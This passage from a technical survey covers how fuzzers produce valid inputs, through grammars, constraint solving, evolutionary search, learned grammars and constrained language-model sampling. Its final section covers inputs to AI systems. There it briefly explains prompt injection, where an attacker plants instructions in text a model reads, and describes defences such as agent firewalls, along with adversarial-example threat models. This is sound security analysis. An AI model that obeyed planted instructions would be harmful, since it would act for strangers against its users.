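Fuzzilli, the JavaScript fuzzer that Google runs on V8, does this with an intermediate language called FuzzIL. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *FUZZILLI*, explain that the fuzzer makes all its changes in this language and then translates the result into JavaScript. An instruction refers to values that earlier instructions produced. In a language of this type, the calculator's `rate = 4` and `rate + 3` might look like this:

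```
v0 = 4
v1 = 3
v2 = v0 + v1
```

When the fuzzer copies the last line into another program, it can rewire `v0` and `v1` to values that exist there. A copied piece of a syntax tree would still contain the name `rate`, which might not be defined in the new program.

Groß and colleagues needed valid programs because they were looking for bugs in the compilers that JavaScript engines use to speed up frequently run code. When a function has run many times on the same type of value, the engine compiles a faster version that assumes the pattern will continue. A bug in this compiler may appear only if a script runs without errors many times and then does something different. Older fuzzers handled faulty scripts by wrapping every statement in code that catches errors, but the compiler treats wrapped code differently, which hides many of its bugs. In six months of testing on the engines of Apple,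 Google and Mozilla, their fuzzer, Fuzzilli, found 17 confirmed security vulnerabilities.

Fuzzilli needs no example scripts, but experts have to design FuzzIL and its mutations, and a tester who wants to fuzz another language has to repeat most of that work. FuzzIL represents only a subset of JavaScript, so the fuzzer can't produce anything outside it. Rewiring also doesn't prevent every error, since a script can still fail by calling a number as if it were a function.

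### Steering a generator with validity feedback

A tester who has a generator for the syntax, but no time to build in the other rules, can use the target program to help find inputs that follow those rules. *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (Padhye, Lemieux and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuzzer that does this by controlling the generator's random choices.

Consider a generator for XML documents. It draws random bits to decide the letters of each tag name, the number of child elements and so on. Zest replaces the random source with a stored sequence of bits, so the same sequence always gives the same document. Suppose one sequence gives:

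```
<foo><bar>Hello</bar><baz/></foo>
```

If Zest changes the bits that produced the letter `f` so that they produce `W`, both outer tags become `Woo`, because the generator stores the name once and writes it twice. If Zest changes the number of children from two to one, `<baz/>` disappears. Flipping bits in the stored sequence changes the document's structure without breaking its syntax, as doing so in the file itself usually would.

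Like other coverage-guided fuzzers, Zest keeps an input that reaches new code. It also keeps a valid input that reaches code no earlier *valid* input had reached, even if an invalid input had already reached it. The second rule pushes the search towards the code that runs after the program's checks.

Padhye and colleagues tested Zest on five Java programs: the build tools Maven and Ant, the bytecode library BCEL, and the JavaScript processors Closure and Rhino. They compared it with AFL and with a Java version of QuickCheck, which runs a generator without feedback. Zest covered between 1.03 and 2.81 times as many branches as these baselines in the code that runs after parsing, and it found ten new bugs there, each in at most ten minutes on average. Feedback was needed for Maven because a simple XML generator without it produced semantically valid documents only 0.09% of the time.

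The low end of that range, 1.03, is barely an improvement, and Zest can't guarantee that any particular input will be valid. It also depends on useful feedback from the target's code. Crump and colleagues give an example where the code doesn't provide it. A function checks ten characters, adds one to a counter for each correct character, and succeeds only if the counter reaches ten. Once each character has been correct in some input, the fuzzer has covered every branch except the last. An input with nine correct characters then adds no more coverage than an input with one. Fratric's libxslt bug was hard to find for much the same reason.

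### Solving the rules symbolically

The tester can instead write the rules down and have a solver find inputs that satisfy them. ISLa, the system that Steinhöfel and Zeller built, takes a grammar and a list of constraints on parts of the derivation tree. It can use the same constraints to check existing inputs. Suppose the constraint is that every XML tag name must have three characters. ISLa works roughly as follows:

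1. It puts an unexpanded tree in a queue, together with the constraint.
2. It expands the tree until a placeholder appears that the constraint applies to, in this case a tag name.
3. It asks Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, for a string of length three. Z3 might answer with three spaces, so ISLa also gives it a pattern that describes what the grammar allows in a name.
4. It puts the answer, say `abc`, into the tree. When no constraints are left, an ordinary grammar fuzzer fills in the rest.

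If a document uses an undeclared name, ISLa looks for a place to insert a declaration, then rechecks the other constraints in case the insertion broke one. Checksums are awkward to express in Z3's language, so a tester has to supply code that calculates them. *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"* (2022) shows how 15 lines of checksum code plug into a constraint for TAR, a format for bundling files.

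Steinhöfel and Zeller wrote constraints for five formats. With all the constraints in place, every input that ISLa generated was valid:

| Format | Valid with grammar alone | Lines of constraints | Median length of valid inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 61% | 4 | 8 and 828 characters |
| reStructuredText (a text markup language) | 34% | 24 | 10 and 31 |
| Small subset of C | 24% | 10 | 1 and 27 |
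| XML | 17% | 18 | 5 and 48 |
| TAR | 0% | 61 | none valid; 4,096 |

The inputs also became less trivial, as the last column shows. ISLa was slower on some formats. For example, it produced 127 valid CSV files a minute, compared with 490 from the grammar alone, but most of those 490 were tiny.

Adding a rule doesn't always help immediately. When Steinhöfel and Zeller required XML documents to declare their name prefixes, the share of valid documents fell from 21% to 14%, because ISLa added more attributes to the tags and some tags ended up with the same attribute twice. Another rule against duplicate attributes raised the share to 100%.

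ISLa did much worse in *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (Limpanukorn, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where it ran for four hours on each of four MLIR projects and produced no valid inputs. MLIR is a framework for building compilers, including many that prepare machine learning models to run on particular hardware. Each project can define its own "dialects", with their own operations and rules.

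One setup used a general MLIR grammar, which contains no dialect's operation names, so the generated names were meaningless. No constraint solver could have fixed that. The other setup used a grammar written for 25 operations from one dialect and three constraints covering declaration before use, duplicate definitions and types. ISLa then generated only programs made of `NoValue`, an operation that does nothing. Removing `NoValue` from the grammar made the solver stall indefinitely. Removing the constraints instead let ISLa produce the other 24 operations, but every program broke the rules.

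Writing this grammar and its constraints took a graduate student at least five hours, followed by several days of debugging. The four projects have a total of 1,493 operations. Limpanukorn and colleagues were promoting their own tool, and someone who knew ISLa well might have got further, but the difficulty of writing the rules is still evidence about the method.

### Evolving candidates until they fit

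It's often easier to start with a wrong answer and improve it than to work out a right one directly, as a symbolic solver tries to do. *FANDANGO* (Amaya Zamudio, Smytzek and Zeller, 2025) generates a population of inputs from the grammar, gives each a fitness score based on how well it satisfies the constraints, and breeds new inputs from the best.

For example, the fitness of the uneven CSV file above could be the share of pairs of rows that have equal numbers of fields. Its rows have two, three and one fields, so no pair agrees and the fitness is 0. If a mutation regenerates the second row with two fields, one of the three pairs agrees and the fitness rises to 1/3. If a later mutation gives the last row two fields as well, the fitness reaches 1. Filtering needed all the rows to agree by chance at once, whereas this search can correct them one at a time. A similar score would solve the problem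 of the ten characters, since each correct character would raise it.

The new inputs come from regenerating subtrees or swapping matching ones between parent inputs, so they always follow the grammar. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) applies the same loop to message exchanges between programs, using trees that also record each message's sender.

In Amaya Zamudio and colleagues' experiments, FANDANGO was one to three orders of magnitude faster than ISLa, with no loss of precision. Testers can also write its constraints in ordinary Python, so they can require, for example, that a voltage field follow a bell curve but stay below a limit.

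However, the search tends to find the easiest way to satisfy a rule. A CSV file with one row automatically satisfies the equal-columns rule because there are no other rows to compare. A file with one column is nearly as easy to reach, since half of all regenerated rows have a single field under the coin-toss scheme. When Crump and colleagues ran FANDANGO with only the equal-columns rule, it produced only files with one row or one column. When they then required exactly three rows and three columns, FANDANGO took more than ten seconds per valid file.

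Their own version, FANDANGO-RS, turns the grammar into data types in the programming language Rust, so that the compiler can optimise the code for that grammar. This made most basic operations roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Generating a CSV file, for example, took about 8 nanoseconds per node of the tree, compared with nearly 29 microseconds for FANDANGO, which is written in Python. Much of that gain probably came from leaving Python, because a Rust version that didn't build the grammar into its types took about 80 nanoseconds per node.

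### Why separate scores work better than a total

Testers often have several goals at once, such as validity and a minimum size. FANDANGO adds up the scores for each goal:

fitness(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x),

where sᵢ(x) is how well input x meets goal i and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. This can trap the search. Suppose we want valid C programs with at least five statements, and the two goals have equal weight. A valid program with one statement scores 1.0 for validity and 0.2 for size, a total of 1.2. A mutation adds two statements that use undeclared variables. The new program scores, say, 0.5 for validity and 0.6 for size, a total of 1.1. The search prefers the shorter program, even though declaring the variables would make the longer one better than either. Giving size more weight would save this program, but it could also fill the population with long, broken ones.

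FANDANGO-RS uses the established algorithm NSGA-II, which keeps the scores separate. One program *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In the example, neither program dominates the other, so they rank equally. The algorithm fills the next population with programs that nothing dominates, then with those that only the first group dominates, and so on. If the last group doesn't fit entirely, the algorithm selects the programs in it whose scores differ most from each other.

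Crump and colleagues tested this on a subset of C without conditional statements, arrays or pointers. They wrote nine rules for validity, including declaration before use and correct types, and used the compiler gcc to check the results. Each run lasted about a minute, including gcc's time, and the figures are averages over five runs. They show how many of the generated programs were valid:

| Goals | FANDANGO | FANDANGO-RS, total score | FANDANGO-RS, separate scores |
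|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 540 of 540 | 2,145 of 2,145 | 2,142 of 2,143 |
| Validity and size | none generated | 0 of 584 | 877 of 939 |

When validity was the only goal, a total score worked as well as separate scores, but the programs rarely had more than a couple of statements. The size goal required at least five statements, with at most one function definition and one structure definition. With this goal added, even the fast Rust version failed completely when it used a total score, so speed alone would not have been enough.

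The 877 programs were still fairly simple. Some contained filler such as `!true;`, which has no effect and is unlikely to break a rule. The tester can ask for larger programs, which slows the search, but still has to notice each shortcut and write a goal that rules it out. ISLa avoids some of this drift toward simple inputs when generating CSV files. It has special code for producing rows with a given number of columns, and it favours inputs that use parts of the grammar it hasn't used yet.

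Because fitness measures how close an input is to being valid, it can also be used to generate programs that break only a few rules. Crump and colleagues generated such programs and gave them to gcc and to CCC, a C compiler written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. In a one-minute run, they found two kinds of invalid program that gcc rejected but CCC accepted. One declared the same variable twice in the same scope, and the other gave a global variable a starting value that wasn't constant.

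Evolutionary search works poorly when an input that almost satisfies a rule scores no better than a random one. If mutations can't raise the score gradually and swaps between parents can't supply the missing piece, the search can only succeed by chance. For a checksum, it is easier to finish the rest of the input and then calculate the value, and attacks on models of tabular data use a similar kind of repair. Evolutionary search also can't determine whether a set of rules is impossible to satisfy, so it may keep running when no valid input exists.

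Neither version of FANDANGO, as described in these papers, uses code coverage to choose inputs. The project page lists coverage guidance among the features planned for 2026. In the meantime, a tester can generate valid inputs with one of these tools and give them to a coverage-guided fuzzer as seeds.

### Learning the format from examples

All four approaches need someone who knows the format. Even writing a plain grammar can be a lot of work if the documentation is poor. *Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (Bastani, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes GLADE, a tool that infers a grammar from a few valid inputs by running the program and checking which other inputs it accepts. GLADE doesn't need the program's source code.

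Suppose the only example is `<a>hi</a>`, from a simple XML-like format. GLADE starts with a language that contains just this string and tries to widen it step by step:

1. It guesses that the whole string can repeat. The program accepts both the empty string and `<a>hi</a><a>hi</a>`, so GLADE keeps the guess.
2. It guesses that `hi` can repeat inside the tags. The program accepts `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`, so it keeps this too. It drops guesses that would split a tag, because the program rejects the results.
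3. It finds that `h` and `i` can appear separately.
4. It guesses that whatever can appear outside the tags can also appear inside them, and the reverse. The program accepts the test strings, and the grammar becomes recursive, with tags nested to any depth.

GLADE also tries replacing individual characters to discover whether other letters are allowed. But it can check only a few strings for each guess, so it sometimes accepts a guess that is too broad, and no method can guarantee to learn the format exactly. Bastani and colleagues therefore judge a learned grammar by its precision, the probability that a string sampled from it is valid, and its recall, the probability that it can generate a string sampled from the real format. GLADE's grammars increased the number of newly covered lines of code by up to six times compared with two other fuzzers, counting only valid inputs.

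GLADE learns a context-free grammar, so it can match the tags in this example only because every tag has the same name, `a`. The grammar may approximate a rule such as declaration before use, but it can't capture the rule in general.

Steinhöfel and Zeller's tool ISLearn looks for rules that a grammar cannot express. It takes common patterns from a catalogue, such as "these two parts are equal", and tries them on parts of sample inputs. It keeps the rules that the samples satisfy, and can generate new inputs to test them. For DOT, a language for describing graphs, it learned that directed graphs use `->` and undirected ones use `--`. The learned rule accepted all 50 valid test files and rejected 42 of 50 invalid ones. It missed some invalid files because it required only one arrow in each statement to be correct. On programs in the language Racket, the best rules accepted 36 of 50 valid files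 and rejected 45 of 50 invalid ones. ISLearn can find only rules that fit its catalogue, but testers can reuse a pattern for many formats, as they did when a pattern from XML helped with Racket.

SynthFuzz, a tool by Limpanukorn and colleagues, takes a fragment from an existing test and puts placeholders in place of the names and types that the fragment shares with its surroundings. It then looks for a similar place in another test, inserts the fragment there and fills the placeholders from the new surroundings, so nobody has to state the rules. The researchers tried it on templates for CloudFormation, Amazon's system for describing cloud services in JSON files. With 557 valid examples and an ordinary JSON grammar, 62.1% of SynthFuzz's templates were valid, compared with 25.2% of Grammarinator's.

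The results on MLIR were more modest. The placeholders reduced the share of failures caused by breaking MLIR's general rules from 30.2% to 15.9%, but only about 7% of the programs were valid with or without them. Many of the programs that no longer broke a general rule broke a dialect's own rules instead. Even so, SynthFuzz covered 1.22 times as many branches as Grammarinator on average across the four projects. Grammarinator covered slightly more on Triton, which has only a few dozen example tests.

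## Sampling valid inputs from a language model

A language model can supply much of what the earlier methods needed an expert to write down. A model trained on large amounts of code tends to give variables a value before using them and to choose names and values a person might have chosen. A tester can ask it for a script that tests a database.

Many of a language model's outputs don't parse. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to generate test scripts for the database engine SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs followed the grammar, partly because the researchers kept the prompt general and put some special requirements, such as a line that sets a timeout, only in the grammar. A tester therefore needs to combine the model's ability to produce realistic inputs with a grammar's guarantee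 of validity.

### What masking gets wrong

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole string w, written P(w), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If L is the set of valid strings, the natural target is

P_L(w) = P(w) / (sum of P(v) over all v in L) for w in L,

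and zero for every other string. If the model writes one valid string twice as often as another, a sampler that hits this target will do the same.

In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser works out which tokens can still lead to a valid string before the sampler picks each one. After `3+`, for example, a calculator's grammar allows `4` or `(` but not `*`. The sampler masks the disallowed tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Every finished output is valid, but the sampler can keep opening brackets and never finish.

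However, masking does not sample from the target distribution. Suppose the model's first token is *a* with probability 0.9 and *b* with probability 0.1. Each token has only one valid continuation, which the model gives probability 0.01 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*.

| | String starting with *a* | String starting with *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
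| Correct share of valid strings | 9% | 91% |
| Share under masking | 90% | 10% |

The correct share for the *a*-string is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or one in eleven. Masking doesn't change the probabilities for the first token, because both options can lead to a valid string. It then leaves only one token available for the next step, so the low probability of the valid continuation after *a* never reduces the chance of sampling the *a*-string.

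Something like this could happen if a model often started sums with `0` because it was writing decimals such as `0.5`. The calculator's grammar has no decimal point, so masking would turn these into sums that start with the integer `0`, which the model would rarely have written without the mask.

To sample correctly, we would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, sampling without constraints, would then complete a valid string. That chance is 0.01 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. For a real format, computing it would require summing the probabilities of a vast number of continuations.

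### Rejection sampling and MCMC

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which generates outputs without constraints and discards the invalid ones. Valid outputs keep their relative frequencies, so the samples exactly follow the model's distribution over valid strings. In the example, 9.9% of outputs are valid, so each valid string takes about ten attempts. At the rate of 2 in 500, each valid SQLite script would take about 250 attempts, and each attempt can use hundreds of tokens.

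Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked sample and correct it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that make a series of random changes and accept or reject each one so that the results approach a target distribution. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Generate a string w with masking.
2. Cut w at some position, keep the part before the cut, and generate a new ending with masking. Call the result w′.
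3. Replace w with w′ with probability min(1, P(w′)q(w | w′) / (P(w)q(w′ | w))), where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current string is w.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and output the final string.

The sum over all valid strings, which nobody can compute, isn't needed because it cancels out of the ratio in step 3.

In the example, suppose the sampler always cuts at the beginning. The ratio for a move from the *a*-string to the *b*-string is (0.09 × 0.9) / (0.009 × 0.1) = 90, so the sampler always accepts that move. It accepts the reverse move with probability 1/90. But masking proposes the *b*-string only 10% of the time, so the share of *a*-strings falls gradually, from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to about 9% after fifty.

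To see whether better sampling helps a fuzzer, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 seeds with each method and gave them to AFL++, a successor of AFL, for one hour. They repeated each run five times. The mean branch coverage was:

| Source of seeds | SQLite | libxml2 (an XML parser) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarinator, no language model | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| Masking | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| MCMC, ten steps | 33.7% | 12.8% |

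The last row shows the best of three MCMC variants, which tends to cut a sample where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. Its samples were slightly further from the target distribution than those of the other two variants, so accuracy can't fully explain its success. The comparison is also a little unfair to Grammarinator, which could have produced far more than 100 seeds with very little computation. The experiment covers one model and two programs, with a single prompt for each program.

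### Remembering what was invalid

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same research group, returns to rejection sampling and makes it less wasteful. A parser can list all the invalid next tokens at every position the model passes through. The paper's method, CARS, stores these tokens in a tree of prefixes and subtracts their probability from all future draws.

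In the example, the first draw will probably start with *a* and be invalid. CARS then rules out every invalid token after *a*, which together account for 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 of the total probability. Of the remaining 0.109, the valid *a*-string has 0.009 and strings that start with *b* have 0.1. The next draw is therefore valid with probability 0.099 / 0.109, or 91%. Once a draw has started with *b*, CARS has ruled out all the invalid strings, so every later draw is valid and the *a*-string has its correct probability of 9%.

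An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, rules out only the error it has just sampled. If the probability of an invalid token after *a* is spread over thousands of tokens, the method has to remove them one at a time. Both methods are exact because they remove only invalid strings, which leaves the relative odds of the valid ones unchanged.

Parys and colleagues compared the methods on libxml2, SQLite and the JSON library json-c, using three small language models. Each method had up to 2,000 attempts to produce 100 valid seeds, and AFL++ then ran on the seeds for an hour, five times over. For libxml2, with seeds from Llama-3.1-8B and no grammar in the prompt, the results were:

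| Method | Generations for 100 seeds | Lines covered (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100 | 7,115 |
| MCMC, ten steps | 1,000 | 7,965 |
| CARS | 440 | 7,985 |

Plain rejection sampling and the older adaptive method both ran out of attempts. CARS and MCMC each covered about 12% more lines than masking. The 20-line difference between them is too small to be meaningful, given margins of error of 264 lines for CARS and 356 for MCMC. However, CARS needed fewer than half as many generations as MCMC.

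The advantage of CARS over masking depends on the set-up. When the prompt included the grammar, masking with the same model covered about 7,845 lines and CARS about 8,035, a difference within the margins of error. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, masking still covered about 900 fewer lines than CARS.

SQLite scripts were much harder to produce. CARS needed between 1,004 and 1,240 attempts without the grammar in the prompt. With the grammar included, it ran out of attempts on two of the three models. On one of these two, a simpler version that rules out only invalid first tokens succeeded, which is odd because CARS also rules out those tokens. For the third model, the main text reports that every exact method failed, but the detailed results list a success for CARS after 1,883 attempts.

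Parys and colleagues had first tried requiring the timeout line in every script. Plain rejection sampling then produced no valid scripts in 2,000 attempts, and fewer than 0.1% of CARS's attempts were valid. CARS learns only about prefixes that the model has already written. If a format leaves the first 19 tokens free but requires a particular token in position 20, two attempts will rarely share the same first 19 tokens, so a failed attempt gives CARS almost no information about the next. Masking forces the required token at that position. Parys and colleagues therefore recommend inexact methods for such cases, though showing the model an example with the required line might also help.

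### Having the model write the generator

All these methods run a language model for every seed, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to have the model write a program that generates inputs. People have long written such programs by hand, but doing so can take enormous effort. Csmith, a well-known generator of C programs, has 80,000 lines of code.

Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025), in *ELFUZZ*, automate this work with an evolutionary search over generators written in Python. ELFuzz starts with one that produces random text, then repeats three steps:

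1. A language model alters the current generators. It may rewrite some missing lines, complete a program that ELFuzz has cut short, or join the beginning of one generator to the end of another.
2. ELFuzz runs each new generator for a limited time and records which parts of the target its inputs reach. It discards any that don't work or are weaker than the current ones.
3. It selects the generators that together reach the most code for the next round.

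One generator counts as stronger than another only if it reaches everything the other reaches and more. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function that checks whether brackets balance. A generator that writes only opening brackets covers six of the function's lines, while one writing closing brackets and asterisks covers 11. A search that compared only the totals might discard the first generator, even though it alone reaches the line that stores an opening bracket. FANDANGO-RS keeps scores separate for much the same reason.

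On seven programs, ELFuzz's generators achieved up to 418.5% more coverage than earlier tools and triggered up to 216.7% more artificially planted bugs. These are the best cases, so it is hard to infer the typical gain from them. In a 14-day run on the constraint solver cvc5, ELFuzz also found five real bugs, three of them exploitable.

Generators written in Python are also easier to inspect than a language model, and they can enforce rules such as declaration before use. They are an alternative to tools such as GLADE, which infer a grammar from examples. Chen and colleagues cite a replication study that raises doubts about GLADE's reported performance.

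### Seeds for languages with few examples

MLIR's dialects, which ISLa couldn't handle and SynthFuzz had great trouble with, are a good test of whether a language model can make up for missing examples. EmitC, a dialect for producing C and C++ code, has only 47 test cases in its official repository. In *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models*, Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni (2025) asked a model for a short EmitC program with a loop. The model got the loop's syntax wrong and used a print operation that doesn't exist.

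The Germinator tool first builds a grammar from the machine-readable definitions that developers write for each dialect's operations. When a definition leaves the syntax to custom C++ code, a language model infers a grammar rule from existing tests, and Germinator checks the rule against those tests. This produced rules for 88.9% of the operations in 91 dialects. For the rest, Germinator uses a generic format that all operations share, which gives the model less guidance.

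A language model then writes seed programs under the grammar's constraints. Germinator filters out programs that break the dialect's other rules and passes the rest to SynthFuzz for mutation. The model needs to produce only a few hundred seeds, because mutation can turn them into millions of programs with little compute.

Germinator covered 10% to 120% more lines of code than the best grammar-based baselines on six MLIR projects. It found 88 previously unknown bugs, of which developers had confirmed 40. One was in EmitC, whose specification allows a loop with no loop variable. The code that checks programs crashed on such a loop because it assumed that the variable was always there.

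Germinator samples with Guidance, a library for grammar-constrained decoding, so its seeds probably have the bias that MCMC and CARS try to remove. This may matter less than it seems, because Vaidya and colleagues argue that a fuzzer shouldn't simply imitate realistic programs. Their ideal distribution multiplies the realistic probability of a program p by the weight

weight(p) = sum of 1 / Pr(e) over every piece of code e that p reaches,

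where Pr(e) is the probability that a realistic program reaches e. Reaching code that only one realistic program in 1,000 reaches adds 1,000 to the weight. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, but coverage-guided mutation pushes the corpus towards it. The idea might also explain why the most accurate MCMC variant didn't give the best coverage.

### Whether language models replace fuzzers

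Language models can also look for bugs directly. BigSleep, Google's language-model system, found a vulnerability in SQLite that existing fuzzing had missed (Project Zero, 2024). SecurityWeek reported that BigSleep's developers thought at the time that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as good at finding vulnerabilities.

The comparison on V8 by Groß tests that view, since Fuzzilli is a fuzzer of that kind. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews new changes to the code and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Which of the two comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

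| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The last row is the most meaningful, and the two systems are nearly tied on it. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates or needed no action, and BigSleep's total included many configuration problems with little effect on security. Groß doesn't compare the costs of finding bugs, because nobody has yet tuned either system to minimize them.

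The overlap matters more for deciding whether one system could replace the other. The 25% figure comes from comparing the actual reports, which tends to underestimate the overlap. For example, developers may fix a bug reported by one system before the other can find it. The experiments behind the 60% figure avoid this problem by testing whether both systems could in principle have found the same vulnerabilities. Neither figure is high enough for one system to replace the other, and Groß recommends running both.

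## What makes an input to an AI system well-formed

A fuzzer can usually learn whether an input is valid by running the program and seeing whether it rejects the input. This rarely works for an AI model. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) contrasts a square-root function, which should raise an error for a negative number, with a neural network that classifies pictures of animals. Given a picture of a car, the network will still name an animal, because it accepts any tensor (the array of numbers that a network takes as input) of the right shape.

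Inputs to AI systems still have to follow rules, but these come from several places, and breaking them has different consequences. In the loan example:

| Source of the rule | Example of a violation | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor shape or token vocabulary | The model expects 20 numbers and receives 19 | The software stops with an error |
| Schema | The age field contains a word | The software rejects the application |
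| Domain rules | The applicant moved in before being born | The software rejects it if someone wrote a check; otherwise the model scores it |
| Preserved meaning or label | The applicant doubles the stated income | The model scores it, but a new decision is no longer evidence of an error |
| Plausibility | The applicant has had 40 jobs in a year | A person or a fraud filter may become suspicious |

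A schema is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a structured message, so checking a message against it is much like parsing. Shape checks can also be hard to pass. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) examines the checks inside PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. Of the inputs from a leading test generator, 29.1% passed these checks, and adding a classifier that predicts which inputs are valid raised the share to 60.7%. But the checks protect individual operations, so a loan application with absurd values can pass them all if it has the right shape.

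### The missing parser

A language model has nothing like the calculator's parser and semantic checks. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define a language model as a function

f: V* → ℝᵈ,

where V is the vocabulary, V* is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, and ℝᵈ contains the model's numerical outputs. The function is defined on every sequence, including those that no real text would produce.

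Models can process token sequences that their tokeniser would not produce. A tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, splits each text in one fixed way, but the vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "cat" might normally be a single token but could also be `c` followed by `at`. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models randomly chosen alternative splits, which the models had never seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, the models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their usual performance.

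An unusual split can even help. Llama-3.1-8B's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into `100`, `000` and `0`. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

The losses can be larger in other languages. When Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages, performance fell by almost 24% on average for Llama-3.1-8B, but only by about 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Models still answer when given strange token sequences, but less accurately, by amounts that depend on the model and the language.

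The main difference from fuzzing is that a sensible prompt and a random string of tokens pass through the same layers of a language model, so a valid input doesn't let a tester reach any deeper into the model than an invalid one.

A parser also records what each part of the input is for, and language models don't do this either. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A developer can pass a user's text to a database separately from the query, which is written in SQL, and the database will then never run that text as an instruction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or from a stranger's email. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions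 in text that the model will read, may never be fully preventable.

### How the constraints come back

But a model seldom works alone. David C recommends surrounding it with ordinary, deterministic software that limits what the whole system can do. Other software can filter what the model receives. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a converter between an assistant and outside agents. The converter passes the assistant only fields from a fixed list and checks the value of each. For a calendar assistant, the list might contain a date, a start time and a type of meeting. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

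*CBCL* (2026) presents a restricted message language for AI agents. It draws on language-theoretic security, a field that attributes many vulnerabilities to a mismatch between the complexity of an input language and what its parser can recognise.

Software of this kind gives the system a grammar again. To reach the model, a tester must generate messages that the converter accepts, a problem fuzzers already solve. But the converter checks only the form of a message, so it would accept a request for a meeting on the wrong day.

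The attacker's own goal also restores constraints. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what realistic attackers would be free to submit, and the answer varies a great deal:

- A spammer can write any message at all, provided that it still advertises the product.
- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to start from that match, but can crop it or add a border as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
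- Someone playing a recording to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room needs the recording to sound innocent.
- A thief trying to fool the face recognition on a stolen phone can show it anything.

The spammer and the streamer must preserve the input's content, because the input is useless to them without it. The recording is constrained by the need to avoid suspicion, and the thief has no such constraint.

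Gilmer and colleagues also considered attackers who must start from a given example and change it so slightly that nobody could notice. They couldn't find a compelling real case of this, though much of the research on defending image classifiers assumes something close to it. That research is often motivated by the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but the attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

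A well-formed input meets constraints set by the surrounding software and by the attacker's goal. An input that breaks the first kind never reaches the model, and one that breaks the second doesn't serve the attacker. Meeting these constraints doesn't make an input travel deeper into the model.

### Real objects and feature vectors

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put these constraints into mathematical form. The problem space Z contains real objects, such as files or loan applications. The feature space X contains the vectors of n numbers that a model computes from them. A feature mapping connects the two:

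φ: Z → X ⊆ ℝⁿ.

The model gives a vector x a score hᵢ(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. An attacker who wants the model to pick class t tries to minimise the attack objective

f_t(x) = (highest hᵢ(x) among the classes other than t) − h_t(x),

which is negative when t wins.

In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f_t(x + δ) negative while respecting some limits Ω, such as the range of a pixel's values. But a bank accepts applications, not vectors, and there may be no application whose features are x + δ. In problem space, the attacker therefore looks for a series of changes T to the real object z that makes f_t(φ(T(z))) negative. The result must satisfy four constraints, which Pierazzi and colleagues together call Γ:

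1. **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code to a program without removing any.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The old and new objects give the same results on a set of tests. The definition relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.
3. **Plausibility.** The new object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
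4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change survives any cleaning that happens before the model sees the object, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Each has a rough counterpart in fuzzing:

| Constraint | Counterpart in fuzzing |
|---|---|
| Available transformations | The mutations the fuzzer can make, such as swapping matching subtrees |
| Preserved semantics | The check, when shrinking an input, that it still reaches the same code |
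| Plausibility | Sampling from a language model to get realistic inputs |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Getting through the lexer, parser and semantic checks with the interesting part intact |

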